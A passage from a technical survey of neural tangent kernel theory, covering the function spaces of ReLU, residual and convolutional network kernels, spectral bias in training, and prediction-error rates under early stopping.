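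Eigenvalue decay alone does not identify the function space, because off the full sphere two kernels can have the same eigenvalues but different eigenfunctions. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, identified the space for two-layer ReLU networks with random biases. On a ball in R^p, or any other bounded region with a Lipschitz boundary, it is

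H^((p+1)/2), with ordered eigenvalues that fall like i^(−(p+1)/p).

On an interval, the kernel's function space is H^1 and its ordered eigenvalues fall like i^(−2). On a disc, the space is H^(3/2) and the eigenvalues fall like i^(−3/2). With ten input coordinates, the space is H^(11/2), but the eigenvalues fall only like i^(−1.1).

The proof has to deal with the odd frequencies from 3 upwards, which K lacks on the full sphere. All the inputs φ(x) lie in the upper half, so no two of them are opposite. A function on this region can therefore be extended smoothly so that it fades to zero before the equator, then copied to the lower half by giving opposite points the same value. The resulting function is even and agrees with the original at every input, so it needs no odd frequencies. Returning to R^p involves a smooth change of coordinates and multiplication by ‖x̃‖, which is smooth and never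 zero. Neither step changes the Sobolev order.

The Laplace kernel has the same function space on these regions, since a Matérn kernel there has order ν + p/2. The match requires biases that start at random values. If they start at zero, the space on a ball around the origin contains functions that are discontinuous at the origin, while H^((p+1)/2) contains only continuous functions. On the sphere, both initializations give the same space.

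*Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function* (2025) gives the corresponding result for training only the last layer of a network with activation max(0, z)^k. On a region in R^p, the function space is H^((p+2k+1)/2). For ReLU (k = 1), this is H^((p+3)/2), one order smoother than the tangent kernel's space, as on the sphere.

These proofs rely on how powers of ReLU scale with their input. Li and colleagues note that their method also covers LeakyReLU, and other activations and architectures whose kernels can be turned into rotation-invariant kernels on the sphere. CELU and tanh networks do not scale this way, so their kernels have a more complicated dependence on input length.

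A finite ReLU network must also stay close to its kernel at inputs of every length. Li and colleagues proved that a network of sufficiently large width m stays close throughout training for all inputs in a ball of radius r, with an error of order at most r² m^(−1/12) √(log m). Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes a network 4,096 times as wide, so the bound guarantees convergence but does not give useful error estimates.

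### How the data density enters

The RKHS depends on the kernel and the set of possible inputs, but not on how often each input occurs. The eigenvalues also depend on the data density, because the kernel's integral operator weights each input by its density. If two densities differ by at most a factor of 2 everywhere, each eigenvalue also changes by at most a factor of 2. The eigenfunctions change as well, so a frequency no longer corresponds exactly to one eigenvalue.

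El Khoury and colleagues show that the power law holds on a bounded region if the input density has an upper limit and stays above some positive constant on at least one small ball. The density may be zero elsewhere, because the inputs in that ball are enough to produce eigenvalues of the required size.

Unbounded inputs also need a limit on the tails of the density. The condition of Li and colleagues is

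density at x ≤ C(1 + ‖x‖²)^(−(p+3)/2).

The map φ squeezes distant regions into thin bands near the equator, which multiplies the density there by ‖x̃‖^(p+1). The kernel also grows with the length of its inputs, which contributes another factor of ‖x̃‖². The condition keeps the density times these two factors bounded. Normal distributions satisfy it in every dimension. On the line, it requires the density to fall at least as fast as x^(−4), which rules out the Cauchy distribution, whose density falls like x^(−2).

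To describe functions outside the RKHS, El Khoury and colleagues need a stronger condition, that the density has positive upper and lower bounds throughout the region. The power spaces between the square-integrable functions and the RKHS are then Sobolev spaces. For example, the function ‖x − c‖^0.25 on a square has a sharp point at c and belongs to H^r only for r < 1.25. It lies outside the RKHS, which is H^(3/2), but inside the power spaces with exponents below 0.83. El Khoury and colleagues used functions like this to test their theory of bilevel problems, in which one regression depends on the solution of another.

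The upper limit on the density also makes near-duplicate inputs unlikely. Such inputs can make the kernel matrix almost singular. With probability at least 1 − δ, no two of n inputs are closer on the sphere than a constant times (δ/n²)^(1/p). For two-layer networks with p ≥ 2, El Khoury and colleagues deduce that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at least of order n^(−8/p) δ^(4/p), up to logarithmic factors.

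Data on a smooth surface of dimension q < p have no density in R^p. Restricting a Sobolev space to such a surface lowers its order by 1/2 for each dimension lost, so H^((p+1)/2) becomes H^((q+1)/2). For data spread evenly over the surface, the i-th largest eigenvalue falls like i^(−(q+1)/q), a rate that depends on q rather than p.

### Residual networks

Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, studied residual networks made of fully connected ReLU blocks of the form

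new value = old value + α × block output,

where α balances the two parts. For two or more blocks, they proved that the eigenvalues on S^d fall like l^(−(d+1)). The function space is therefore the same as for a fully connected ReLU network. Without biases, the kernel off the sphere also has the form ‖x‖ ‖x'‖ times a function of the angle.

The reason is visible near u = 1. One block turns the similarity u of two inputs into

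(u + α²κ1(u))/(1 + α²).

With u = 1 − t, this is 1 − t plus a multiple of t^(3/2), as in a network without skip connections. The derivative kernel κ0 again contributes the t^(1/2) term that determines the function space. According to Belfer and colleagues, residual networks produce functions of the same order of smoothness as fully connected ones, and only the constants can differ. Tirer and colleagues had suggested that residual networks produce smoother functions.

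Those constants depend strongly on α. For B blocks and a kernel scaled to equal 1 at identical inputs, the coefficient of t^(1/2) is

−(1 + α²B)/(√2 π(1 + α²)).

The table translates this into the bandwidth h of the Laplace kernel with the same coefficient.

| Network | h for 10 blocks or hidden layers | h for 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| Residual, α = 1 | 1.14 | 0.12 |
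| Residual, α = 1/√B | 3.46 | 3.17 |
| Residual, α = 1/B | 5.77 | 6.22 |

With α = 1, as in the original residual networks, the kernel becomes more peaked with depth, though at about half the rate of a fully connected network's kernel. With α = 1/√B or smaller, it keeps roughly the same shape as depth increases. Belfer and colleagues found that sharply peaked kernels classified less accurately on UCI datasets and on two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

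A very small α has a different drawback in networks without biases. If α shrinks faster than 1/√B, the blocks' combined effect vanishes as B grows, and the kernel approaches that of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues at odd frequencies l ≥ 3 then approach zero. For any finite B ≥ 2, these eigenvalues still decay as l^(−(d+1)), but with a small constant. Adding biases or choosing α = 1/√B avoids the problem.

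### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small filters to many patches of an image, so its tangent kernel treats a pattern within one patch differently from one that depends on distant pixels. For example, a network with one hidden layer might read a 28-by-28 image in 49 separate patches of 16 pixels, with different output weights for each patch. Its kernel is then a sum of 49 patch kernels, and every function in the kernel's space is a sum of functions of single patches. The product of two pixels in different patches is smooth, but it lies outside this space because it can't be written as such a sum.

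High-frequency functions of a single patch have much smaller norm in a convolutional network's function space than high-frequency functions of the whole image have in a fully connected network's. If each patch has unit length, it lies on S^15, where the largest ReLU eigenvalues at frequency l fall like l^(−16). The whole image, scaled to unit length, lies on S^783, where they fall like l^(−784). Further convolutional layers combine neighbouring patches, so the convolutional network's function space can also include functions of distant pixels.

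Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, analysed deep convolutional ReLU kernels with and without skip connections. In both cases the eigenvalues follow power laws with similar rates, so the bias towards low frequencies is similar. Skip connections strengthen the bias towards local patterns, perhaps because they pass features of small patches directly to later layers. At finite depth, they also lower the kernel matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which allows gradient descent to converge faster.

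Geifman and colleagues imitated the convolutional tangent kernel by applying simpler kernels repeatedly, first to 3-by-3 image patches and then to 3-by-3 patches of the resulting kernel values. They compared the results on CIFAR-10.

| Kernel | Accuracy, 50,000 training images (%) | Accuracy, 2,000 training images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional NTK | 66.4 | 43.9 |
| Repeated Laplace | 65.2 | 44.2 |
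| Repeated γ-exponential | 67.0 | 45.2 |
| Repeated Gaussian | 66.8 | 45.0 |

The Gaussian version did slightly better than the tangent kernel at both sizes, so ReLU's particular order of smoothness gave no visible advantage here.

### Other activations and normalisation

The calculation for residual ReLU blocks suggests that skip connections do not change the smoothness of the function space for other activations of finite smoothness s ≥ 1. The block's similarity becomes (u + α²φ̂(u))/(1 + α²), where φ̂ is the activation's NNGP kernel, scaled to equal 1 at u = 1. The added u is smooth, so the first fractional exponent near u = 1 remains s + 1/2, and the tangent kernel should have exponent s − 1/2. If biases keep every eigenvalue positive and of the right size, the condition that Holzmüller and Schölpple use to identify Sobolev spaces gives H^(d/2+s−1/2), as without skip connections. This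 is only an expectation, because the theorem of Belfer and colleagues covers only ReLU.

A similar sketch applies to layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. At infinite width, both numbers are the same for all inputs on the sphere. Normalising before the activation should then only rescale the kernel. Normalising after a ReLU layer turns κ1(u) into

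(κ1(u) − 1/π)/(1 − 1/π).

This has the same fractional exponent, so the Sobolev order at any fixed depth should not change. But its slope at u = 1 is about 1.47 instead of 1, so small differences between inputs grow by that factor per layer, and deep kernels should be more sharply peaked. A proof would also have to show that the gradients through the normalisation step add no rougher term to the tangent kernel.

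Off the sphere, layer normalisation changes how functions depend on the length of the input. A network without biases that normalises its first layer gives the same output for x and 2x, so its functions are constant along rays from the origin. With random biases, the normalised first layer depends only on φ(x), and the kernel loses the factors ‖x̃‖ and ‖x̃'‖. Because these factors are smooth, the order on a ball should stay the same.

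This reasoning does not extend to batch normalisation, which computes each neuron's mean and standard deviation over a batch of examples. During training, the output for one input depends on the other inputs in its batch, so a kernel of only two inputs cannot describe it.

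## How fast each frequency is learned, 2019 to 2026

In the kernel regime, each component of the training error shrinks at its own constant rate, given by an eigenvalue of the kernel. If the training inputs cover the sphere S^d evenly and densely, the components are spherical harmonics, and the error at frequency l falls like exp(−tμ_l). Cutting it to 5 per cent of its starting value takes t = ln(20)/μ_l, or about 3/μ_l. For an activation of finite smoothness s ≥ 1, and a network with biases, μ_l falls like l^(−(d+2s−1)), so the training time grows like

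l^(d+2s−1).

This preference for low frequencies is called spectral bias. The table shows how many times longer training takes when the frequency doubles.

| Activation | s | Circle | S² | S⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| CELU | 2 | 16 | 32 | 4,096 |
| max(0, x)³ | 3 | 64 | 128 | 16,384 |

On S², training a thousand times longer therefore raises the highest frequency learned by a factor of 10 for ReLU networks but only about 4 for CELU networks.

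A larger learning rate η speeds up all frequencies equally, but only up to a point. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error at frequency l by 1 − ημ_l. If η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, the component with that eigenvalue grows instead of shrinking. The number of steps needed to learn frequency l therefore depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to μ_l.

The l² power law for the time to learn frequency l is accurate only at high frequencies. For a two-layer ReLU network on the circle, with biases initialized to zero and only the hidden layer trained, the exact eigenvalues imply that frequency 6 takes about 74 times as long to learn as frequency 1, compared with 36 times under the power law.

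### Infinitely smooth activations

For tanh, GELU and other infinitely smooth activations, training time grows faster than any power of l. Some papers call this growth exponential. For example, *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications* (Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the eigenvalues for tanh and GELU as decaying exponentially. Holzmüller and Schölpple's general theorem proves only that the decay is faster than any power, and the details can vary a lot, as they do for two-layer networks on the circle.

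With the error function erf as the activation, the eigenvalues decay exponentially. The tangent kernel without biases has singularities at u = ±3/2, so on the circle the eigenvalues fall by a factor of about 2.6 per unit of frequency. Frequency 21 takes about 20,000 times as long to learn as frequency 11, compared with 3.6 times as long under the l² rule for ReLU. The Gaussian kernel, which is the tangent kernel of another smooth activation, has eigenvalues that fall roughly like 1/(2^l l!), faster than any exponential.

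For tanh the decay is slower than exponential. A neuron with incoming weights of length R computes tanh(R cos θ), up to a rotation. For large R, the Fourier coefficients of this function fall like exp(−πl/(2R)), so neurons with long weights contribute most of the high frequencies. Such neurons are rare, because the probability of length R falls like exp(−R²/2). Averaging the squared coefficients over R gives eigenvalues of roughly

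exp(−1.5(πl)^(2/3)),

with the main contribution from R near (πl)^(1/3). High frequencies are still very slow to learn, but a straight line on a plot of log μ_l against l would be the wrong prediction.

### Low frequencies first

Experiments on ordinary networks showed the same pattern before anyone had worked out these rates in full. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network of width 256 on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, …, 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points on an interval. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. Small random changes to the trained weights damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones.

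They also trained the network to separate two classes of MNIST digits after adding a wave sin(k‖x‖) to the labels, and measured the error against the clean labels. Low-frequency noise raised the lowest error the network reached. High-frequency noise hardly affected it, because the network fitted the true labels before the noise.

Rahaman and colleagues explained the effect without assuming a fixed kernel. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Fourier transform falls at least as fast as k^(−2) at high frequency k, and faster in most directions when the input has several coordinates. The gradient of this transform with respect to the weights decays at most one power of k more slowly, which limits how much a small change in the weights can reduce a high-frequency error. This gives an upper limit on the learning speed, whereas the kernel calculation predicts the speed itself.

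Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies along a curve more easily when the curve has a complicated shape in the input space. Suppose the inputs lie on a helix with coordinates (z, cos 20πz, sin 20πz), and the target is sin 20πz. The target oscillates ten times as z goes from 0 to 1, but it is a linear function of the network's inputs.

### Measured training times

Basri and colleagues tested the predicted powers in 2019. They trained a network on evenly distributed inputs with a single harmonic as the target, stopped when the error fell to 5 per cent of its initial value, and repeated this for different frequencies. The shallow networks had 4,000 hidden neurons for the circle and 16,000 for S². The deep ones had 256 per layer, far fewer than any convergence proof requires.

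| Network | Inputs | Predicted power of l | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no biases, even frequencies | circle | 2 | 2.15 |
| Two layers, biases | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers, biases | circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Residual, ten hidden layers | circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| Two layers, no biases, even frequencies | S² | 3 | 2.74 |
| Two layers, biases | S² | 3 | 2.87 |
| Residual, ten hidden layers | S² | 3 | 3.13 |

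All the measured powers are within 0.3 of the prediction. The experiment tests only how training time grows with frequency, because Basri and colleagues scaled the theoretical curves to match the measured times. With cross-entropy loss on a classification task, which the theory does not cover, the measured power on the circle was 2.34.

The networks took slightly longer than predicted to learn very low frequencies. Basri and colleagues attribute this to the random initial function, which affects short training runs more. The bias-free two-layer networks cannot learn odd frequencies from 3 upwards, so the table covers only even frequencies for them. All the tests used simple targets on simple inputs, and Basri and colleagues left open whether results based on lazy training apply to large practical systems.

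Depth changes how fast a network learns moderate frequencies. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, computed the eigenvalues of tangent kernels of different depths. At high frequencies, all the kernels' eigenvalues fell at nearly the same rate, with powers of about 1.94 on the circle and 2.80 on S². At lower frequencies, the deep kernels' eigenvalues fell more slowly. A deep network should therefore learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, while a shallow network should take much longer to learn 6 to 10.

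### Unevenly distributed data

Real data are denser in some regions than in others. For the circle, the effect follows from the corner in the ReLU tangent kernel. An eigenfunction f with eigenvalue λ satisfies

∫ k(x, z) p(z) f(z) dz = λf(x),

where p is the density of the data. Differentiating twice turns the corner of k at z = x into a spike, which picks out the value of p·f at x. For a two-layer network with only its hidden layer training, Basri and colleagues show that the result is

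f''(x) = −p(x) f(x)/(πλ).

Where p is constant, the solutions are waves whose frequency l satisfies λ = p/(πl²), so the time to learn frequency l there is proportional to l²/p. In a region with four times the density of another, the network learns a given frequency four times as fast, or a frequency twice as high in the same time.

If the density of the training data is piecewise constant, learning a wave of frequency l on the whole circle provably takes time of order l²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density. On the sphere S^d, the conjectured time is of order l^(d+1)/p*.

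To test the circle result, Basri and colleagues trained a two-layer network on data with three regions whose densities had the ratio 1:2:4. Learning was faster in the denser regions by median factors of 1.96 and 3.89, close to the predicted 2 and 4. On S², they made one half of the sphere 2, 3 or 4 times as dense as the other and measured speed-ups of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, all lower than conjectured. They attribute the gap to the experiments' sensitivity to how the points were sampled, but did not test this explanation.

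Uneven density in the training data also complicates early stopping, because a network may fit high-frequency noise in a dense region before it learns a low-frequency trend in a sparse one.

*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) removes the restriction to piecewise constant densities. It treats a weighted sum over the training points as an approximation to an integral, with weights that depend on the data, and proves that frequency bias persists for nonuniform data.

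### The slowest component of a finite dataset

A finite dataset has a slowest component, whose rate is the smallest eigenvalue λ0 of the kernel matrix. This is the number that sets the guaranteed convergence rate in the proof of Du and colleagues. A rough estimate shows how it depends on the activation. If n points are spread evenly over S^d, neighbours are about n^(−1/d) apart, so the data can distinguish frequencies only up to about n^(1/d). At that frequency the eigenvalue of K/n is of order n^(−(d+2s−1)/d), and multiplying by n gives

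λ0 of order n^(−(2s−1)/d), or δ^(2s−1) for points a distance δ apart.

With the usual mean squared error, using 100 times as much data on S² makes the slowest component take about 1,000 times as long to learn for ReLU and 100,000 times as long for CELU.

Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal (2019), in *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets*, proved bounds that show a similar dependence on smoothness. They studied two-layer networks with only the hidden layer training, and inputs of unit length that are at least δ from being parallel. If some derivative of the activation jumps, λ0 can be no smaller than a fixed power of δ and 1/n. For a jump in the second derivative, as in ELU, the bound is a constant times

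δ³ n^(−8)/log n.

The factor δ³ agrees with the rough estimate for s = 2, but the estimate does not include the factor n^(−8), which is 10^(−24) for 1,000 examples. The bound proves that λ0 shrinks no faster than a power of n, but it is far too loose to predict a training time.

Smooth activations have no such general guarantee, and for polynomial activations λ0 is zero once the dataset is large enough. For tanh and SiLU, Panigrahi and colleagues show that λ0 can be as small as exp(−c n^(1/(2q))), for some constant c > 0, when the data span only q dimensions and q is small compared with log n. This is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n, and a significant fraction of the other eigenvalues can also be tiny.

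The problem disappears if the data span enough dimensions and meet another mild condition. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates, which give about 4.7 million products of two coordinates. That is far more than the 50,000 training images, so quadratic functions may be enough to fit arbitrary labels. If so, the network does not need high frequencies, which it learns slowly with smooth activations. This reasoning fails if the images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension.

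Panigrahi and colleagues also show that a sufficiently deep network avoids the problem even when the data span few dimensions. At any fixed depth, the eigenvalues for tanh still fall faster than any power of l, so the depth must grow as the data become denser.

Later bounds cover more datasets but only for ReLU networks. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) needs no assumption about how the data were generated or how their dimension compares with n. Its bounds depend on how close the inputs are to lying on a common line through the origin. For deep networks, its upper bound does not account for how well separated the inputs are.

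For random data off the sphere, El Khoury and colleagues give a lower bound on the eigenvalue of order n^(−8/p) in p dimensions. This is the fourth power of the typical smallest distance between two inputs. The rough estimate suggests the first power for ReLU, so the true eigenvalue may be much larger than the bound.

### Networks that solve differential equations

To solve u'' = g with a physics-informed network, one trains the network u so that u'' − g is close to zero at many points. A ReLU network with one input is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero except at the kinks, and training on this loss cannot bring it closer to g. The activation therefore has to be smoother than ReLU, but extra smoothness slows the learning of high frequencies.

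On the circle, differentiating a wave of frequency l twice multiplies it by −l², so the kernel for u'' has eigenvalues l⁴μ_l. For an activation of smoothness s, these fall like l^(−(2s−4)). The kernel is finite at identical inputs only if their sum is finite, which requires s ≥ 3, so CELU, with s = 2, is not smooth enough. With s = 3, training time grows like l², the same power as for a ReLU network in ordinary regression. Each further order of smoothness multiplies the training time by another l². For infinitely smooth activations, the factor l⁴ from differentiation makes little difference.

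Holzmüller and Schölpple suggest activations of finite smoothness for the kernel analysis of such networks, though they have not tested them on differential equations. Many applications use tanh, as do Xie, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Hard-Constraint PINNs*. They study solutions of the form

u = A + B·N,

where N is the network, A has the required boundary values and B is zero on the boundary. Since A and B are fixed, the tangent kernel of u is B(x)K(x, x')B(x'), where K is the network's own kernel. The kernel that governs the error in the differential equation also contains derivatives of B, so the choice of B affects how fast training goes.

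Xie and colleagues infer from the kernel limit that each component of this error decays exponentially at a rate given by its eigenvalue. The limit assumes an infinitely wide network trained by plain gradient descent with tiny steps. Their measurements show how far practical training is from this limit. They solved a one-dimensional equation using a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, which they trained with two methods. The faster method combined Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss.

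| Measurement | Plain gradient descent | Adam, then L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Time (seconds) | 202 | 48 |
| Final loss | 2.64 | 0.00000236 |
| Growth in the size of the kernel matrix | 129-fold | 16-fold |

Under plain gradient descent, the kernel matrix grew 129-fold, so even this run does not follow the predictions from the initial kernel. Xie and colleagues still describe it as broadly consistent with lazy training because the kernel stabilised after about 5,000 passes.

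The initial kernel was still useful for comparing choices of the boundary function B. Xie and colleagues measured its effective rank, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which is 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates and n if all n are equal. Runs with a higher initial effective rank tended to have a lower final error after training with Adam and L-BFGS. The correlation was −0.671 over 21 runs in one dimension, excluding four that failed numerically, and −0.987 in two dimensions. The study did not compare activations.

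Ghosh and colleagues compared activations on a physics problem whose loss contains no derivatives. They used networks to find conformal correlators, which describe how quantities at different points are related in theories that look the same at every scale. The loss enforces a symmetry between the function's values at z and 1 − z and fixes the function's value at one point. Infinitely many functions satisfy these conditions, but small networks with tanh or GELU typically came within a few per cent of the known correlators. ReLU networks gave less smooth and less accurate results.

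The accuracies are measured, but the explanation for them relies on the kernel limit. Ghosh and colleagues argue that training selects the function with the smallest RKHS norm among those that meet the conditions, and that correlators are unusually smooth. Their networks had only 64 or 128 neurons per layer and were trained with Adam, so the kernel result does not strictly apply. They also recovered some correlators without a network, by fitting polynomials with a penalty on the high-order terms. This supports the idea that smoothness identifies the right function, but it does not show that the tangent kernel is why networks find it. Slow learning of high frequencies helps in this problem, but it delays convergence when a network is trained to solve a differential equation whose solution has sharp features.

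## Prediction error in the kernel regime, 2019 to 2026

Early stopping keeps a network from fitting high-frequency noise, but it also makes the network miss the target's own high frequencies. One can use the kernel's eigenvalues to calculate the best balance between these two effects and the resulting error at new inputs.

### Bias, variance and effective dimension

Suppose that n inputs cover the sphere S^d evenly, and that each label is g(x) plus independent noise of variance σ². The data then determine each harmonic's coefficient up to a random error of variance about σ²/n. Ridge regression multiplies the estimate at frequency l by μ_l/(μ_l + λ), if the loss averages the squared errors instead of adding them up. The expected squared error is roughly

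Σ [λ/(μ_l + λ)]² g_(l,i)² + (σ²/n) Σ [μ_l/(μ_l + λ)]²,

where both sums run over all harmonics. The first term is the squared bias, the part of the target that the fit leaves out. The second is the variance, which comes from fitting noise. It is at most σ²N(λ)/n, where

N(λ) = Σ μ_l/(μ_l + λ)

is the effective dimension. A harmonic with μ_l much larger than λ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one with μ_l much smaller than λ adds almost nothing. N(λ) is therefore roughly the number of harmonics that the fit can use. An ordinary linear model with N coefficients has the same variance, σ²N/n.

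If the kernel's space is H^q, its eigenvalues fall like l^(−2q), and the fit uses frequencies up to about F = λ^(−1/(2q)). There are about F^d harmonics below this cut-off. For a target in H^r, the frequencies above F contribute a squared error of order F^(−2r) at most. The total is therefore of order

F^(−2r) + σ²F^d/n.

The two terms balance at F = n^(1/(2r+d)), which gives the rate

n^(−2r/(2r+d)).

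No method can improve on this exponent for all targets in H^r. One hard case is a target made of F^d bumps that cover the sphere, each with width 1/F and height F^(−r), and each pointing up or down at random. Their derivatives of order r have size about 1, so the H^r norm stays bounded as F grows. Each bump contains about n/F^d examples, whose average noise has variance σ²F^d/n. Once F exceeds n^(1/(2r+d)), this noise is large enough that every method gets the direction of many bumps wrong, which adds about F^(−2r) to the squared error.

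The ReLU tangent kernel's space is H^((d+1)/2), so for a target only just smooth enough to belong to it, r = (d+1)/2 and the squared error falls as n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)). On S² the exponent is 3/5, and with 100,000 examples the best fit uses frequencies up to about 10, or around 100 harmonics. Vakili and colleagues quote the same exponent from earlier work by Wang and colleagues on two-layer ReLU networks, but as a rate for the norm of the error. The exponent fits the squared error, because an error norm that fell this fast would beat the optimal rate.

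### A smoother kernel does not lower the error

For CELU on S², the corresponding exponent is 5/7, so a hundred times as much data divides the error by about 27, compared with 16 for ReLU's exponent of 3/5. But the CELU rate requires a target in H^(5/2), while the ReLU rate requires only one in H^(3/2). The kernel's own order q does not appear in the optimal rate and only affects how long training must last to reach the right cut-off frequency.

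Gradient flow for a time t leaves a fraction e^(−tμ_l) of the target at frequency l, so t plays the part of 1/λ. Reaching the cut-off F takes a time of order F^(2q), and the best stopping time is therefore

t = n^(2q/(2r+d)).

The table applies this to three targets on S². With the right stopping time, both kernels reach the best exponent for each target.

| Target | Best exponent | Stopping time, ReLU | Stopping time, CELU | Ridge exponent, ReLU | Ridge exponent, CELU |
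|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H^(3/2) | 3/5 | n^(3/5) | n | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| H^(5/2) | 5/7 | n^(3/7) | n^(5/7) | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| H^10 | 10/11 | n^(3/22) | n^(5/22) | 3/4 | 5/6 |

For a target in H^(3/2) and 10,000 examples, CELU needs a training time of order 10,000, and ReLU one of order 250.

Ridge regression does worse on the smoothest target because of saturation. It shrinks even a single low-frequency harmonic by the factor μ_l/(μ_l + λ), which leaves a squared bias of about λ²/μ_l². Extra smoothness in the target cannot reduce the squared bias below order λ², so the rate stops improving once r reaches 2q. Gradient flow does not saturate, because the unfitted fraction of the harmonic falls exponentially in t.

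### Early stopping in wide networks

A sufficiently wide network stays close to kernel regression throughout training, so the two have nearly the same error if training stops at the same time. El Khoury and colleagues proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with p ≥ 2 input coordinates, random biases and a paired initialisation. Their networks reach the optimal rate, with p in place of d, up to a factor of (log n)^4. The target may be rougher than the functions in the kernel's space, as long as r > 1/2.

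El Khoury and colleagues bound the average error over all datasets and initialisations, whereas earlier results allowed a small probability of failure. Because a rare failure with an enormous error could dominate the average, they replace the trained network by zero whenever the initial weights or the training inputs fail one of four checks, for example when the kernel matrix is too close to singular. In their bilevel experiments with sharp-pointed targets on a square, they subtracted a constant for the errors that do not depend on the sample size being varied. The remaining error fell at close to the predicted rates, whose exponents were between 0.51 and 0.59, as that sample grew from 100 to 25,600.

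In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) extended the rate to ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers and inputs in a cube, for targets with r > p/2. They also showed that the kernel of these networks has the same function space, H^((p+1)/2), that El Khoury and colleagues found for one hidden layer.

The required width is a power of n, and known guarantees are weak when width is the limiting factor. Welper (2024), in *Approximation Results for Gradient Flow Trained Neural Networks*, studied training with unlimited data, where only the number of neurons limits accuracy. The error falls as a power of the width, but more slowly than for classical methods, such as splines, with the same number of coefficients. The theorem assumes a lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues, which Welper checked only numerically for the smooth activations the theorem covers.

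### Choosing the stopping time from the data

The best stopping time depends on r, which is usually unknown, so people often hold back some examples and stop training when the error on them starts to rise. Under the discrepancy principle, training uses all the examples and stops when the mean squared training error falls to the noise variance σ², because the remaining error then looks like noise.

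The simple version of this rule is too crude to achieve a rate better than n^(−1/2) in general. For normal noise, the mean square of n noise values differs from σ² by about σ²√(2/n). With 10,000 examples this difference is 0.014σ², while the hoped-for prediction error on S² is of order 0.004.

Celisse and Wahl improved the stopping rule by giving more weight to the components of the training error with large eigenvalues. The weighted noise has an expected mean square of σ²N/n, where N is an effective dimension, and it fluctuates less than the unweighted noise. But their rule needs a smoothing level, and a poor choice makes training stop too early. In September 2026, Nguyen and Mücke solved this problem in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* by requiring the weighted error to pass the test across a range of smoothing levels. They proved that their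 rule reaches the optimal rate for every target in the kernel's space and doesn't require the target's smoothness or the eigenvalue decay as inputs.

The rule also sets the network's width, increasing it until the error from having finitely many neurons is small enough. The proof takes σ² as known and covers two-layer networks. It requires an activation with a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU and CELU. It also requires the effective dimension to grow like a power of t, which excludes tanh and GELU because their effective dimension grows more slowly than any power. On the sphere, this leaves activations with finite smoothness s ≥ 3 and at most linear growth.

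Nguyen and Mücke tested the new rule on Gaussian kernel regression, using 200 synthetic datasets of 1,000 examples each and a dataset on the strength of concrete. The new rule had more stable stopping times and lower test errors than Celisse and Wahl's rule, which tended to stop too early. They did not report tests on trained networks.

### Error at the worst input

A small mean squared error still allows large errors in small regions. Vakili and colleagues bounded the error at every input on S^d. If the kernel's space matches that of a Matérn kernel of order ν, the largest error is at most of order

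n^(−ν/(2ν+d)),

up to logarithms. On S² this is n^(−1/6) for ReLU, where ν = 1/2, and n^(−3/10) for CELU, where ν = 3/2. For comparison, the root mean squared error for ReLU falls like n^(−3/10). The worst-case rate is slower because one isolated bump can be much taller than many bumps with the same total norm. A bump of width w can have height w^ν, and noise hides it until about w^(−d−2ν) examples are available.

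The proof measures complexity by the maximal information gain,

γ(n) = max ½ log det(I + K/λ),

where the maximum is over all sets of n inputs. This is the most that n noisy measurements can reveal about a function drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel. Repeating one measurement n times gives only ½ log(1 + n/λ) if k(x, x) = 1, whereas n well-separated inputs give much more. Up to logarithms, γ(n) equals the effective dimension of the best such dataset, and it grows like n^(d/(2ν+d)).

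The bound on prediction error comes from the Gaussian process's posterior variance, which measures how uncertain the function's value at x remains after n measurements. Each new measurement is taken where this variance is largest. The variances at the chosen inputs add up to at most a constant times γ(n), and the maximum variance never rises as data accumulate. After n steps, the variance is therefore at most of order γ(n)/n everywhere. The prediction error is at most a slowly growing factor times the square root of the variance, which gives the rate above.

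This argument assumes a target in the kernel's function space with a known bound on its norm, noise without heavy tails, and inputs chosen by uncertainty. It does not apply to data that leave part of the sphere empty. To test the bound, Vakili and colleagues generated targets from the tangent kernels of ReLU, squared ReLU and cubed ReLU, and fitted them with up to 8,192 examples on S¹, S² and S³. The error fell at least as fast as predicted. It fell faster for smoother activations and more slowly in higher dimensions. The experiment does not show whether the bound is tight, because the targets were finite sums of kernel functions, which are smoother than the worst-case functions in the space.

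### Learning while choosing

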